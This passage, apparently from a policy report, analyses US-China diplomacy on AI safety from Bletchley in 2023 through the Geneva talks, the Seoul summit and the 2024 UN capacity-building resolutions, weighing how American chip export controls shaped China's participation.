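- support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI;
- keep talking, and meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to study and discussion. It did not require them to stop training a model, test one or let foreigners inspect one. It accepted that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". Other passages, including one supporting AI capacity-building in developing countries, also suited Beijing's existing positions. The text did not mention chips or export controls. China could sign without endorsing the controls or giving anything up.

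Signing the declaration required little of China, but China did accept language on catastrophic harm and loss of control that was more specific than anything in its own Initiative. Sim, writing in the *South China Morning Post* (*AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*), called the declaration the first international agreement signed by both China and the United States since a fishing accord in 2018. That description leaves out the call to action on military AI that both countries had endorsed in The Hague in February.

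The second day was more restricted. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair listed the participants in a session on testing AI models: Britain, the United States, the European Union, eight other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company was on the list. China took part in the general discussion of risks but not in the session with the developers whose models caused the most concern.

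China's absence from the list doesn't show that it was unwilling to discuss testing. Eighteen of the 29 signatories, including India and Brazil, were missing from the list, and the British hosts decided who took part in the summit. Wu had called for a testing system the day before.

### What the two governments agreed at Woodside

Two weeks after Bletchley, Xi and Biden met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed to restore military contacts, cooperate against the illegal drug trade and start talks on AI. The White House had not included AI in its list of shared problems after the two leaders met in Bali a year earlier. The American and Chinese readouts described the agreement on AI talks differently.

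| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement on AI | Government talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | Dialogue and cooperation in various areas, including "government talks on AI" |
| Other mentions of AI | None | Xi names AI, with climate change, as a field of common interest; Biden is ready to strengthen cooperation on it |
| Technology restrictions | The US will keep its advanced technology from undermining its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment" | Export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests"; the US should lift its unilateral sanctions |

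The White House described the talks as being about AI risk and safety, while the Chinese side did not specify their subject. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) does not use the words "risk" or "safety" in any of its passages on AI. It lists AI among the fields for "mutually beneficial cooperation", a category broad enough to include trade in the technology.

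The difference may have been only one of drafting style. Beijing may also have wanted room to raise chips and access to technology at talks that Washington expected to be about the dangers of AI. *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023) reports that Biden described the plan at his news conference as expert discussions on the safety and risks of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement "modest" and noted that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear. The two sides held the talks in Geneva in May 2024.

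Xi objected to the chip controls and agreed to the AI talks at the same meeting. Neither government said in its readout that one issue depended on the other. Biden did not offer to loosen the controls, and Xi did not publicly demand this as a condition for the talks. The White House also announced continued consultations on export control enforcement, which gave the two governments a separate place to discuss the controls. The Chinese ministry did not mention these consultations in its readout.

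### Two readings at the time

Some observers saw Bletchley as evidence that the two governments could cooperate on AI despite their rivalry. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre told Sim that the declaration was "very significant" because both powers had put aside their differences. He called AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for a meeting between Xi and Biden, and the two leaders took it up thirteen days after the summit closed.

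Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the situation with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite their poor relations. The comparison is helpful because Washington and its allies were also restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc at the time. It is limited because the treaty mostly constrained countries without nuclear weapons, protecting an advantage the two superpowers shared, while in AI the United States was trying to protect its advantage over China itself.

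Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought cooperation was unlikely. "We've declared something close to economic war on China", he told Henshall and Gordon, pointing out that Washington had tightened the chip controls only weeks before the summit. He added that American diplomats often saw China put its wider contest with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change and space debris. In August 2022, for example, Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan.

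Drexel suggested that joining the safety discussion might at least buy China time for its own AI development, but the Bletchley Declaration did not require American companies to slow down, so China gained little time from it. He also described how the controls might encourage cooperation. If Chinese leaders decided that the controls made it impossible to keep up, they might push for strict international safety rules to hold back American developers. There was little sign of this in late 2023. Xi's Initiative called for equal rights to develop AI and the open sharing of technology, but did not propose a limit on the most advanced models.

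At Woodside, Xi agreed to AI talks less than a month after the US tightened its chip controls, which counts against the simplest version of Drexel's view. But Drexel's doubts were about real cooperation, and an agreement to hold talks, with no date or agenda, is a weak test of them. Ghiasy and Trager were right that the rivalry did not prevent contact. Neither Bletchley nor Woodside could show whether the two governments would accept limits on what they did.

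### Had China already committed itself?

A sceptic could object that China's attendance reveals little about the October rule, because the summits were already scheduled and China simply didn't cancel its plans. Britain had sent its invitation a month before the rule, and Asia-Pacific leaders were already due to meet in San Francisco in November.

The objection is partly right about Bletchley, because China may have accepted the invitation before the rule. The public record shows only that it had accepted by 26 October. But China could easily have cancelled. The British government was openly preparing for nobody from Beijing to come nine days after the rule, less than a week before the summit. China could also have sent a junior diplomat or had Wu use his speech to attack the controls.

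China's signature was a separate decision. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that on 19 October, two days after the rule, Sunak was still pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm". Beijing therefore gave its final consent to the text after it knew about the new controls. It had already attended a summit in The Hague without signing the American declaration on military AI, which showed that it was prepared to attend and withhold its signature.

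The Woodside meeting is harder to dismiss as a commitment made before the rule. During the week of Bletchley, Sim could write only that expectations of a meeting between Xi and Biden were growing. The agreement to hold AI talks was also new, and Xi publicly consented to it four weeks after the rule. Diplomats may have drafted it earlier, and Xi had many other reasons to want a successful visit, from military contacts to the Chinese economy. Still, the two governments had met at Bali without announcing anything on AI, and Beijing could have left AI out again with little effect on the rest of what they agreed.

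## December 2023 to July 2024: the Geneva talks and the Seoul summit

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. China protested there against American restrictions on its AI sector. A week later South Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit, the successor to the Bletchley summit. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

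### Chip measures in the spring of 2024

Washington adjusted its existing chip controls twice in these months but issued no major new rule. On 29 March BIS released a long revision of its October 2023 rule, and the revision took effect on 4 April. Most of it corrected errors and clarified wording, for example by making clear that the controls on chips also cover laptops that contain them. It did not change the thresholds for processing performance and performance density, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 to China without a licence.

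The other change concerned Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, chips and telecoms equipment. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but the Commerce Department had licensed some American companies to keep supplying it with less sensitive products. On 7 May, a week before Geneva, the department confirmed that it had revoked some of those licences. The decision affected Intel, which supplied Huawei's laptop processors, and Qualcomm, which supplied phone chips. Republican members of Congress had complained in April, when Huawei launched a laptop for AI applications with a new Intel processor. Developers don't train large AI models on laptop and phone chips, so the decision hurt Huawei more than Chinese AI.

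Chinese officials had good reason to expect more US restrictions. BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024) mentioned an American plan to keep the proprietary models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT out of Chinese and Russian hands. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, noted that such a measure would add to the chip controls and to proposed limits on Chinese access to cloud computing.

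US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met in Beijing in April, weeks after the revised rule took effect. The Huawei decision gave China a fresh pretext to cancel, but the talks went ahead.

### Who went to Geneva, and what they wanted

The talks took place at a hotel and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs translated, describe the composition of the delegations.

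| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Bodies represented | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the state economic planner); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

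Neither government listed its defence ministry among its participants. China also didn't list its Ministry of Commerce, which handles trade in chips, although the US Commerce Department took part.

American officials tried to lower expectations before the talks. According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*, they told reporters that they were not seeking a joint statement or any other specific result. The article also described the officials leading the American side as mid-tier. The US wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, how each government dealt with them at home, principles of AI safety and the role of international governance. American officials ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one of them added.

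Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) quoted a US official as saying that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and security fields in ways that often undermined American and allied security. The State Department had also been pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but US officials would not say whether they would raise this in Geneva.

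The Chinese Foreign Ministry described a broader agenda, telling the state news agency Xinhua that the two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI and global governance, according to PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. A month after the meeting, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegates there had tried to get the limits on technology transfers reversed and had proposed joint research and development projects on AI. American officials had publicly ruled out both before the meeting.

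### Two readouts of one meeting

Both governments published readouts and called the exchange constructive.

| | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, global governance and "other issues" of concern; AI's part in economic and social development |
| Main message | AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy | The UN should lead on governing AI; China is willing to coordinate with others, including the US |
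| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans did not say which misuse they meant. The Chinese ministry's equally brief sentence about the restrictions does not mention chips, and Washington had also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies the year before. RSIS nevertheless thought the sentence "clearly refers" to export controls, which is the natural reading because Beijing had complained about those the most.

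The English versions differ in tone. In the Geopolitechs version, China took a "stern stance" on the restrictions. In CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its website, China made clear its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". In both versions, the protest is one sentence near the end. At least in public, Beijing did not make further talks conditional on an end to the restrictions.

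The readouts have less in common on substance. Only the Chinese one lists points both sides agreed on: that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that the two governments should carry out what their presidents had decided. Geopolitechs summed this up as very limited consensus, with no agreement or material outcome.

### Why the talks produced little

The US government had said before the Geneva talks that it didn't want an agreement, so the lack of one is not evidence that the talks failed. The Americans who later called the talks a disappointment were complaining about the quality of the conversation.

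The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), draws on four people who attended. They said the American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates then dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. The newspaper does not say which delegation the four belonged to.

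Seth Center has been the harshest critic. In an interview broadcast by the US public radio network NPR and published in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the United States had taken the presidents' instructions seriously while the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He found the Chinese delegates professional and courteous, but thought they had chosen not to take AI risk seriously.

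Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives more weight to who attended. He writes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI." In his account, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

China's published list of delegates only partly fits this description. A diplomat responsible for North America led the delegation, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting as part of its relations with Washington. But four of the six Chinese bodies represented work mainly on technology, industry or the domestic economy. Those bodies may have sent generalists, or the diplomats may have done most of the talking.

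The Ministry of Commerce's absence from the list suggests that the Chinese delegates came to Geneva to protest the export controls and perhaps to test the American position. It would have made sense to bring the ministry if Beijing had hoped to negotiate the controls away. However, the planning commission and the industry ministry also have a strong interest in chips and could have supplied the expertise.

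Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations. The first was that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The chip controls could easily have fed that suspicion. The United States was restricting China's access to computing power and wanted to keep its own lead, and now it was suggesting that powerful AI might be too dangerous to build without restraint. A Chinese official could have seen this as a second way of slowing China down. But Sullivan was talking about American proposals for limits in general, and he did not say that Beijing would have trusted them without the chip controls.

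His other explanation is that China was less worried. He thought Chinese leaders regarded American discussion of losing control of AI as "a bit abstract", since China was focused on using AI in its economy. In private, Xi and Wang Yi seemed to him to accept that the technology required some cooperation, but the Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours". If he is right, the talks would probably have had little substance even without the controls.

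Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI as they claimed. He told the newspaper that China's lag was not a strategic choice, and that leaders of its top AI laboratories had openly complained about a shortage of computing power. If he is right, the chip controls mattered a great deal to Beijing, and its claim that American fears were theoretical may have been partly a negotiating position.

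All these recollections date from 2026, when Washington was deciding how to approach new talks with Beijing, and they include advice. Center, for instance, wanted American negotiators to lower their expectations and insist on verifying any agreement. Reports from the time of the Geneva talks were milder. The Japan Times wrote that month that officials on both sides had stressed a shared desire to prevent nightmare scenarios, such as a computer starting a nuclear war. Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk* says that Geneva brought no significant results but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work.

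The two versions are compatible, since in seven hours of talks Chinese officials could have taken the risk of accidental nuclear war seriously and still brushed aside the idea of an AI system escaping human control. They would have had decades of familiarity with the nuclear risk but very little with loss of control. After Woodside, the two presidents reached only one significant agreement on AI, in November 2024, and it was about nuclear weapons.

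Unofficial talks in Thailand, held at the same time as those in Geneva, suggest that Chinese experts were willing to discuss AI risks in detail. DefenseScoop interviewed two American participants, the retired general Jack Shanahan and an unnamed former official, for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Their group had been discussing AI for several years. It began with definitions, because the two sides meant different things by "autonomous weapon", and moved on to a voluntary code of conduct and ways of testing military AI.

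The former official said Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, while the Americans used simulated crises to make the discussion more concrete. In one exercise, an algorithm-controlled weapon kills the other country's pilot by mistake. The participants quickly realised that, at a tense moment, nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the weapon. The group therefore worked on standards for testing and for investigating accidents, which the Americans hoped to complete in Thailand.

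The account comes only from the American side, and accidents with weapons are easier to imagine than the loss of control over an advanced general-purpose model. The group also had years to get past general statements, while the officials in Geneva had one day. Still, the account is evidence against the idea that the Chinese would discuss only chips.

Singer writes that a bargain of chips for safety was "rejected in 2024", but does not say who proposed it or on what terms. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates asked for relief from the controls and offered joint research, both of which China wanted. A bargain would also have needed a Chinese promise on safety, and neither readout mentions one.

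### The missing second round

Both governments presented the Geneva talks as the first in a series. An American official told reporters beforehand that the results would influence later rounds, and China's readout described the talks as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States wanted to continue the talks. According to China-US Focus, one possible subject for later rounds was how each country was aligning frontier AI systems with human values.

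No second round took place under Biden. Neither side is known to have refused one, and China's conduct that summer suggests that it would have announced a refusal. In July it publicly suspended separate talks with Washington on arms control and nuclear proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, but it made no such announcement about the AI dialogue. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, the Chinese summary of his meetings with Wang Yi still listed a second round of AI talks, to be held at an "appropriate time".

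In their 2026 interviews, neither Center nor Sullivan says that China turned down another meeting. A Chinese refusal would have helped Center's argument that Beijing had not been serious, so his silence is some evidence that there was none. Beijing may simply not have followed up. The Geneva talks took place less than six months before a US presidential election, and Chinese officials had an obvious reason to wait for the result. Sullivan's remark that they saw the dialogue as a long-term process is consistent with that, but neither he nor Center says that the election caused the delay.

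According to Sullivan, the reluctance after January 2025 was on the American side. He said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but the new administration took a more laissez-faire view and "didn't seem particularly interested". RSIS had warned in the week after the Geneva talks that a Trump administration might suspend them. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) describes the result as a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety, which ended in 2026.

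The end of the Geneva dialogue is therefore poor evidence that the chip controls drove China away from talks with Washington. The two sides spent part of the dialogue's only meeting on the controls, and the controls may have made Chinese officials less eager for another. But no official on either side has publicly cited them as the reason there was no second meeting.

### The Seoul summit

The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024 with an online session for leaders, and ministers met in person the next day. China took part only on the second day, and reports differ on why. Michigan Public (2024) cited the South Korean presidential office as saying that China did not plan to participate in the leaders' session, which suggests that China chose not to attend. The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that the hosts had not invited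 China to that session, and that Beijing had confirmed that an official would attend the ministers' meeting.

The Asia Business Daily supports the second version. When it asked the presidential office why China had not been invited, an official replied that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who had attended the year before. China had been at Bletchley, so the official probably meant the smaller session on the second day there, which had also left China out. The South Korean guest list was close to that session's, with the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore.

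The summit produced texts from three different groups:

| Text | Who joined | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Not at the leaders' session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 technology companies | One Chinese company |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

The number of signatories in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, matches the leaders' guest list plus South Korea. The hosts had not invited China to agree to the text, so its absence from the signatories was not really a refusal.

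Chinese officials did attend the ministers' meeting, as did representatives of Chinese companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that China "engaged" in the day's discussions on AI safety, but does not list it among the signatories of the ministers' statement. The British government looked forward to more work with China and did not explain why China had not signed.

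Of the 28 countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul list, and Ireland belongs to the EU, which signed. China's absence was not part of a general retreat by developing countries from a Western-led process, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the new statement.

The statement's contents may partly explain this. At Bletchley, governments had agreed to study the risks and keep talking. In Seoul, they agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which an AI model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without measures to reduce them. The examples were a model helping people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The signatories wanted proposals ready to discuss at the next summit, in France, and committed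 to working together on safety testing.

Such a threshold could become a standard for judging Chinese models, and Beijing would have had reason to be wary of one that came out of a process led by South Korea, Britain and their allies. It had also said in Geneva, eight days earlier, that the United Nations should lead in governing AI. Either reason would explain why China did not sign, even without the chip controls. The controls might have added to Chinese distrust of Western hosts, but China had signed at Bletchley just after Washington tightened them, and they had changed little since.

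Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large models, joined American and other firms in making the voluntary company commitments. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced systems, and to set its own thresholds beyond which it would not release a model. These thresholds resembled an idea in the ministers' statement, which the Chinese government had not signed.

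## China's capacity-building resolution at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by Chinese diplomats on AI capacity building, or help for poorer countries to use AI. Forty days earlier, China had attended the Seoul ministers' meeting but had not signed its statement. The United States co-sponsored the resolution, even though the American chip thresholds of October 2023 were still in force and the two governments had clashed over technology restrictions in Geneva seven weeks before the vote.

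### Two resolutions in four months

The Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI in March, led by the United States. American diplomats negotiated the text over several months with more than 120 countries, including China, Russia and Cuba, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* quotes the American representative, who introduced the resolution, as saying that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". China then led four rounds of consultations with member states on its own text, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

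| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 78/265 | 78/311 |
| Draft submitted | 11 March 2024, by 55 countries | 25 June 2024, by 28 countries |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| The other power | China joined as a later sponsor | The United States joined as a later sponsor |
| Sponsors in the end | 123 | 143 |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |

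Neither resolution is binding. Both were adopted without a vote because no government insisted on one, so the lists of sponsors better indicate active support. The two lists overlap heavily, but some of the differences follow political lines. India, Lithuania and the Philippines, which all had disputes with Beijing at the time, sponsored only the American resolution, while Russia, Iran and Cuba sponsored only the Chinese one.

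*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution that China co-sponsored, encourages member states to identify and test for risks before deployment, let users and third parties report flaws and incidents afterwards, invest in security and other safeguards, and promote human oversight of automated decisions. AI safety researchers also ask for these measures. The resolution also contains a long passage on assistance to developing countries, including funding, access to computing resources and technology transfer.

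China's resolution in the UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), reaffirmed the US-led resolution from March and repeated its opening pledge to narrow the gaps in AI between and within countries. It encouraged states to finance training, technical assistance, research cooperation and joint laboratories, and asked the UN Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries. A law journal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution*, calls the Chinese resolution a "follow-up". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary and that the American one was "more general".

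The United States likely supported China's resolution partly because China had joined the American one in March, though it did not describe its support as a trade. Refusing would also have meant opposing help for poor countries.

### The clauses on access to technology

Most of the Chinese text has no bearing on chips. A few clauses might, and they differ in how far they go.

Paragraph 5 encourages developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to share knowledge and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". China regards itself as a developing country, so it could present itself as a recipient as well as a donor. But the quoted phrase, which also appears several times in the American text, leaves a supplier free to refuse. Paragraph 4, in which states agree to "lift obstacles" to the benefits of AI, also closely follows American wording, and neither paragraph gives China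 a claim to restricted chips.

Attention centered on paragraph 6, in which the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The preamble defines that life cycle as running from the stage before design to a system's retirement, including sale and procurement. A chip isn't an AI system, but nobody can train a large model without chips, so a rule on who may buy them is naturally part of the business environment. The American rules treat buyers differently depending on whether they or their parent companies are headquartered in China, which many people would call discriminatory.

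The clause is nevertheless a weak basis for a legal argument against the controls. It doesn't mention export controls, name any government that has fallen short, or set a test for discrimination. Its wording is also common at the UN. The 2030 Agenda, the organisation's main statement of development goals, already calls for an open and non-discriminatory trading system, and both AI resolutions reaffirm that agenda.

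In a more pointed line of the preamble, governments noted "with concern" that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI and global cooperation on it. Chinese officials often describe unilateral sanctions as breaches of international law, and Xi Jinping's initiative of October 2023 had already objected to them. The American preamble has no such line. Its warning covers people designing or using AI in ways that break international law, whereas the Chinese line could apply to anything a state does. The Chinese line is vague enough, though, that both Russia and Ukraine could sponsor the text, and the United States, which considers its chip controls lawful, could accept it without admitting anything.

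Both resolutions cover only the non-military domain, and the Chinese one adds that it "does not touch" military development or use of AI. BIS had justified the chip controls mainly on military grounds, so American officials could also argue that the controls fell outside the Chinese resolution, even though they restricted civilian companies too.

China got less than it wanted on the role of the UN. Fu said China wished to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but in paragraph 12 of the resolution, governments support a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a much older and less controversial idea. Elsewhere they recognise only that the UN system has an important role in AI capacity building.

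### A veiled reply to the controls?

The best evidence that China meant the business-environment clause as criticism of the United States is what Fu said on the day of the vote. He criticized a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reports that he called on Washington to lift "these sanctions" and said China did not think the American actions fostered an inclusive business environment. China had submitted its draft four days after the Treasury announced the proposed rule.

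Those dates are weak evidence of a connection. Four rounds of consultations would hardly fit into four days, so the clause was probably in the draft before the Treasury acted. The Assembly adopted essentially the same wording that China had submitted on 25 June, so the United States had seen the clause when it added its name. Fu was talking about investment, and he applied the resolution's language to American technology policy in general, which includes more than chip controls.

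Premier Li Qiang soon linked the phrase more closely to chips. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, he called for free trade in equipment, stable supply chains and a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). State media also featured the clause prominently in reports on the resolution, including Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024).

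The clause's wording is ordinary enough for Washington to endorse, but Chinese officials could later quote it against American restrictions with the authority of the whole Assembly. It doesn't look like a response to any particular chip rule, since such complaints dated back to 2021 and the most recent American changes to the chip thresholds were more than eight months old.

At the same press conference, Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" and hoped for closer cooperation on AI. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* reports that he also warned that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody. In the same week, China was protesting against American restrictions and working with American diplomats on a shared text, much as it had done at Woodside.

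### What followed, and what China delivered

The Shanghai conference that Li opened also issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), which begins by acknowledging "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024) lists AI safety among its main themes, along with promoting the technology, setting up ways to govern it and involving the public. Cai Cuihong, a specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the declaration was meant to extend the principles of Xi's 2023 initiative. The declaration is weaker evidence of international agreement than the UN text, because it was a conference statement on Chinese terms and other governments conceded nothing by letting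 it pass.

In early September the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held a first workshop on capacity building in Shanghai. On 25 September China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting at UN headquarters in New York, where more than 80 countries and international organisations were represented, according to Geopolitechs. There Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an "AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All". As set out by Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, the plan contains ten actions in five areas:

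- building AI and digital infrastructure with other countries;
- developing AI models together, applying them in industry and supporting open-source communities;
- training people from developing countries;
- creating language resources and improving data;
- sharing policies and technical methods for testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI.

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of member states that promotes a cause but cannot make binding decisions. China and Zambia convened the group's first meeting in New York that December.

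Wang reported that nearly 40 countries had taken part in the September workshop, and he promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. That promise was the only target in his speech with both a quantity and a deadline. He gave no figures for funding, computing power or the number of people to be trained. The attendance figure comes from the Chinese government, which ran the workshop, and does not show what participants learned or later used.

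Even so, China had begun to act on the resolution within two months, organising an event with the UN and setting itself a target that others could check. In July 2026 the state economic planner and other departments issued a further plan for international cooperation. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source AI, and came with ten case studies.

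Infrastructure was the part of the 2024 plan most vulnerable to the chip controls. The October 2023 rule also covered chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, so a Chinese firm that offered to build a data centre in Africa would have had to use less powerful chips or Chinese ones, which China's own developers also needed. Training courses and open-source models were easier to provide. The limits on infrastructure gave Beijing a practical reason, apart from any resentment, to make American restrictions part of its message to developing countries.

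In New York, Wang urged governments not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and said that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony". He didn't name the United States. For his audience, the argument linked China's grievance about access to advanced chips with the developing world's grievance about access to AI in general. The two differed greatly in scale, since China had some of the world's leading AI companies while many of the countries in the room lacked reliable internet connections.

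### Does capacity building count as safety work?

Critics see this diplomacy mainly as a bid for influence. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as "largely symbolic" and part of a contest with Washington for supremacy in AI. Chinese accounts partly support that view. Xinhua presented the resolution as proof of China's "pivotal role", and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that it reflected China's position as a responsible major country. Poorer countries make up most of the General Assembly, and a state that trains their officials and helps build their networks can expect goodwill when they vote on rules for AI.

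China probably pursues capacity-building partly to gain influence, but that doesn't settle whether the work concerns safety. The United States also sought to lead with its own resolution, and few people conclude from this that the resolution's provisions on testing are insincere. It is fairer to judge the Chinese work by how much its texts contain about risk.

The July resolution is weaker on risk than the American resolution adopted in March. Its main sentence on risk closely follows one in the American text but is milder. In March governments agreed that badly designed or malicious AI systems "pose risks", and listed harms such as discrimination, damage to reliable information, accidents and threats from malicious actors. In July they agreed that such systems "could pose potential risks and challenges", with no list. Later paragraphs mention minimising risks, countering algorithmic bias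 and weighing the dangers of open-source AI, but contain nothing on testing before deployment or reporting incidents. Neither resolution repeats the language on catastrophic harm that China had accepted at Bletchley.

The Chinese reply is that safety depends on capacity. The AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), which explains the September plan, argues that safety and governance are vital parts of capacity building. There is a good case for this, because a government without trained staff can't test the systems it buys, investigate an accident or enforce a rule, however many declarations it has signed. It would also have trouble taking part in international negotiations on AI risk, which a few rich countries dominated. The July resolution can also draw on the stronger American provisions, which governments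 reaffirmed in its preamble.

But spreading powerful models and the skills to adapt them also gives more people the means to misuse them, so assistance improves safety only if it includes safeguards. The September plan is better than the resolution in this respect, because its fifth area, on testing, certification and regulation, is recognisably safety work. However, that area is one of the vaguer ones. China is "ready to" share its methods, while the plan's only numerical promise concerns workshops and seminars in general. The official English text, reproduced on a law professor's blog, lcbackerblog (2025), opens with the aim of bridging the AI and digital divides.

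The way the Foreign Ministry groups these documents points slightly the other way. Its arms control department keeps a list of China's positions on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, which includes the capacity-building plan, the Shanghai Declaration and a paper on military AI. Fu, a former head of that department, told reporters in July that governments needed to reduce the dangers of AI, and he backed a proposal for a separate resolution on military AI. The ministry evidently saw development and security as related, though how it groups documents is weak evidence of its priorities.

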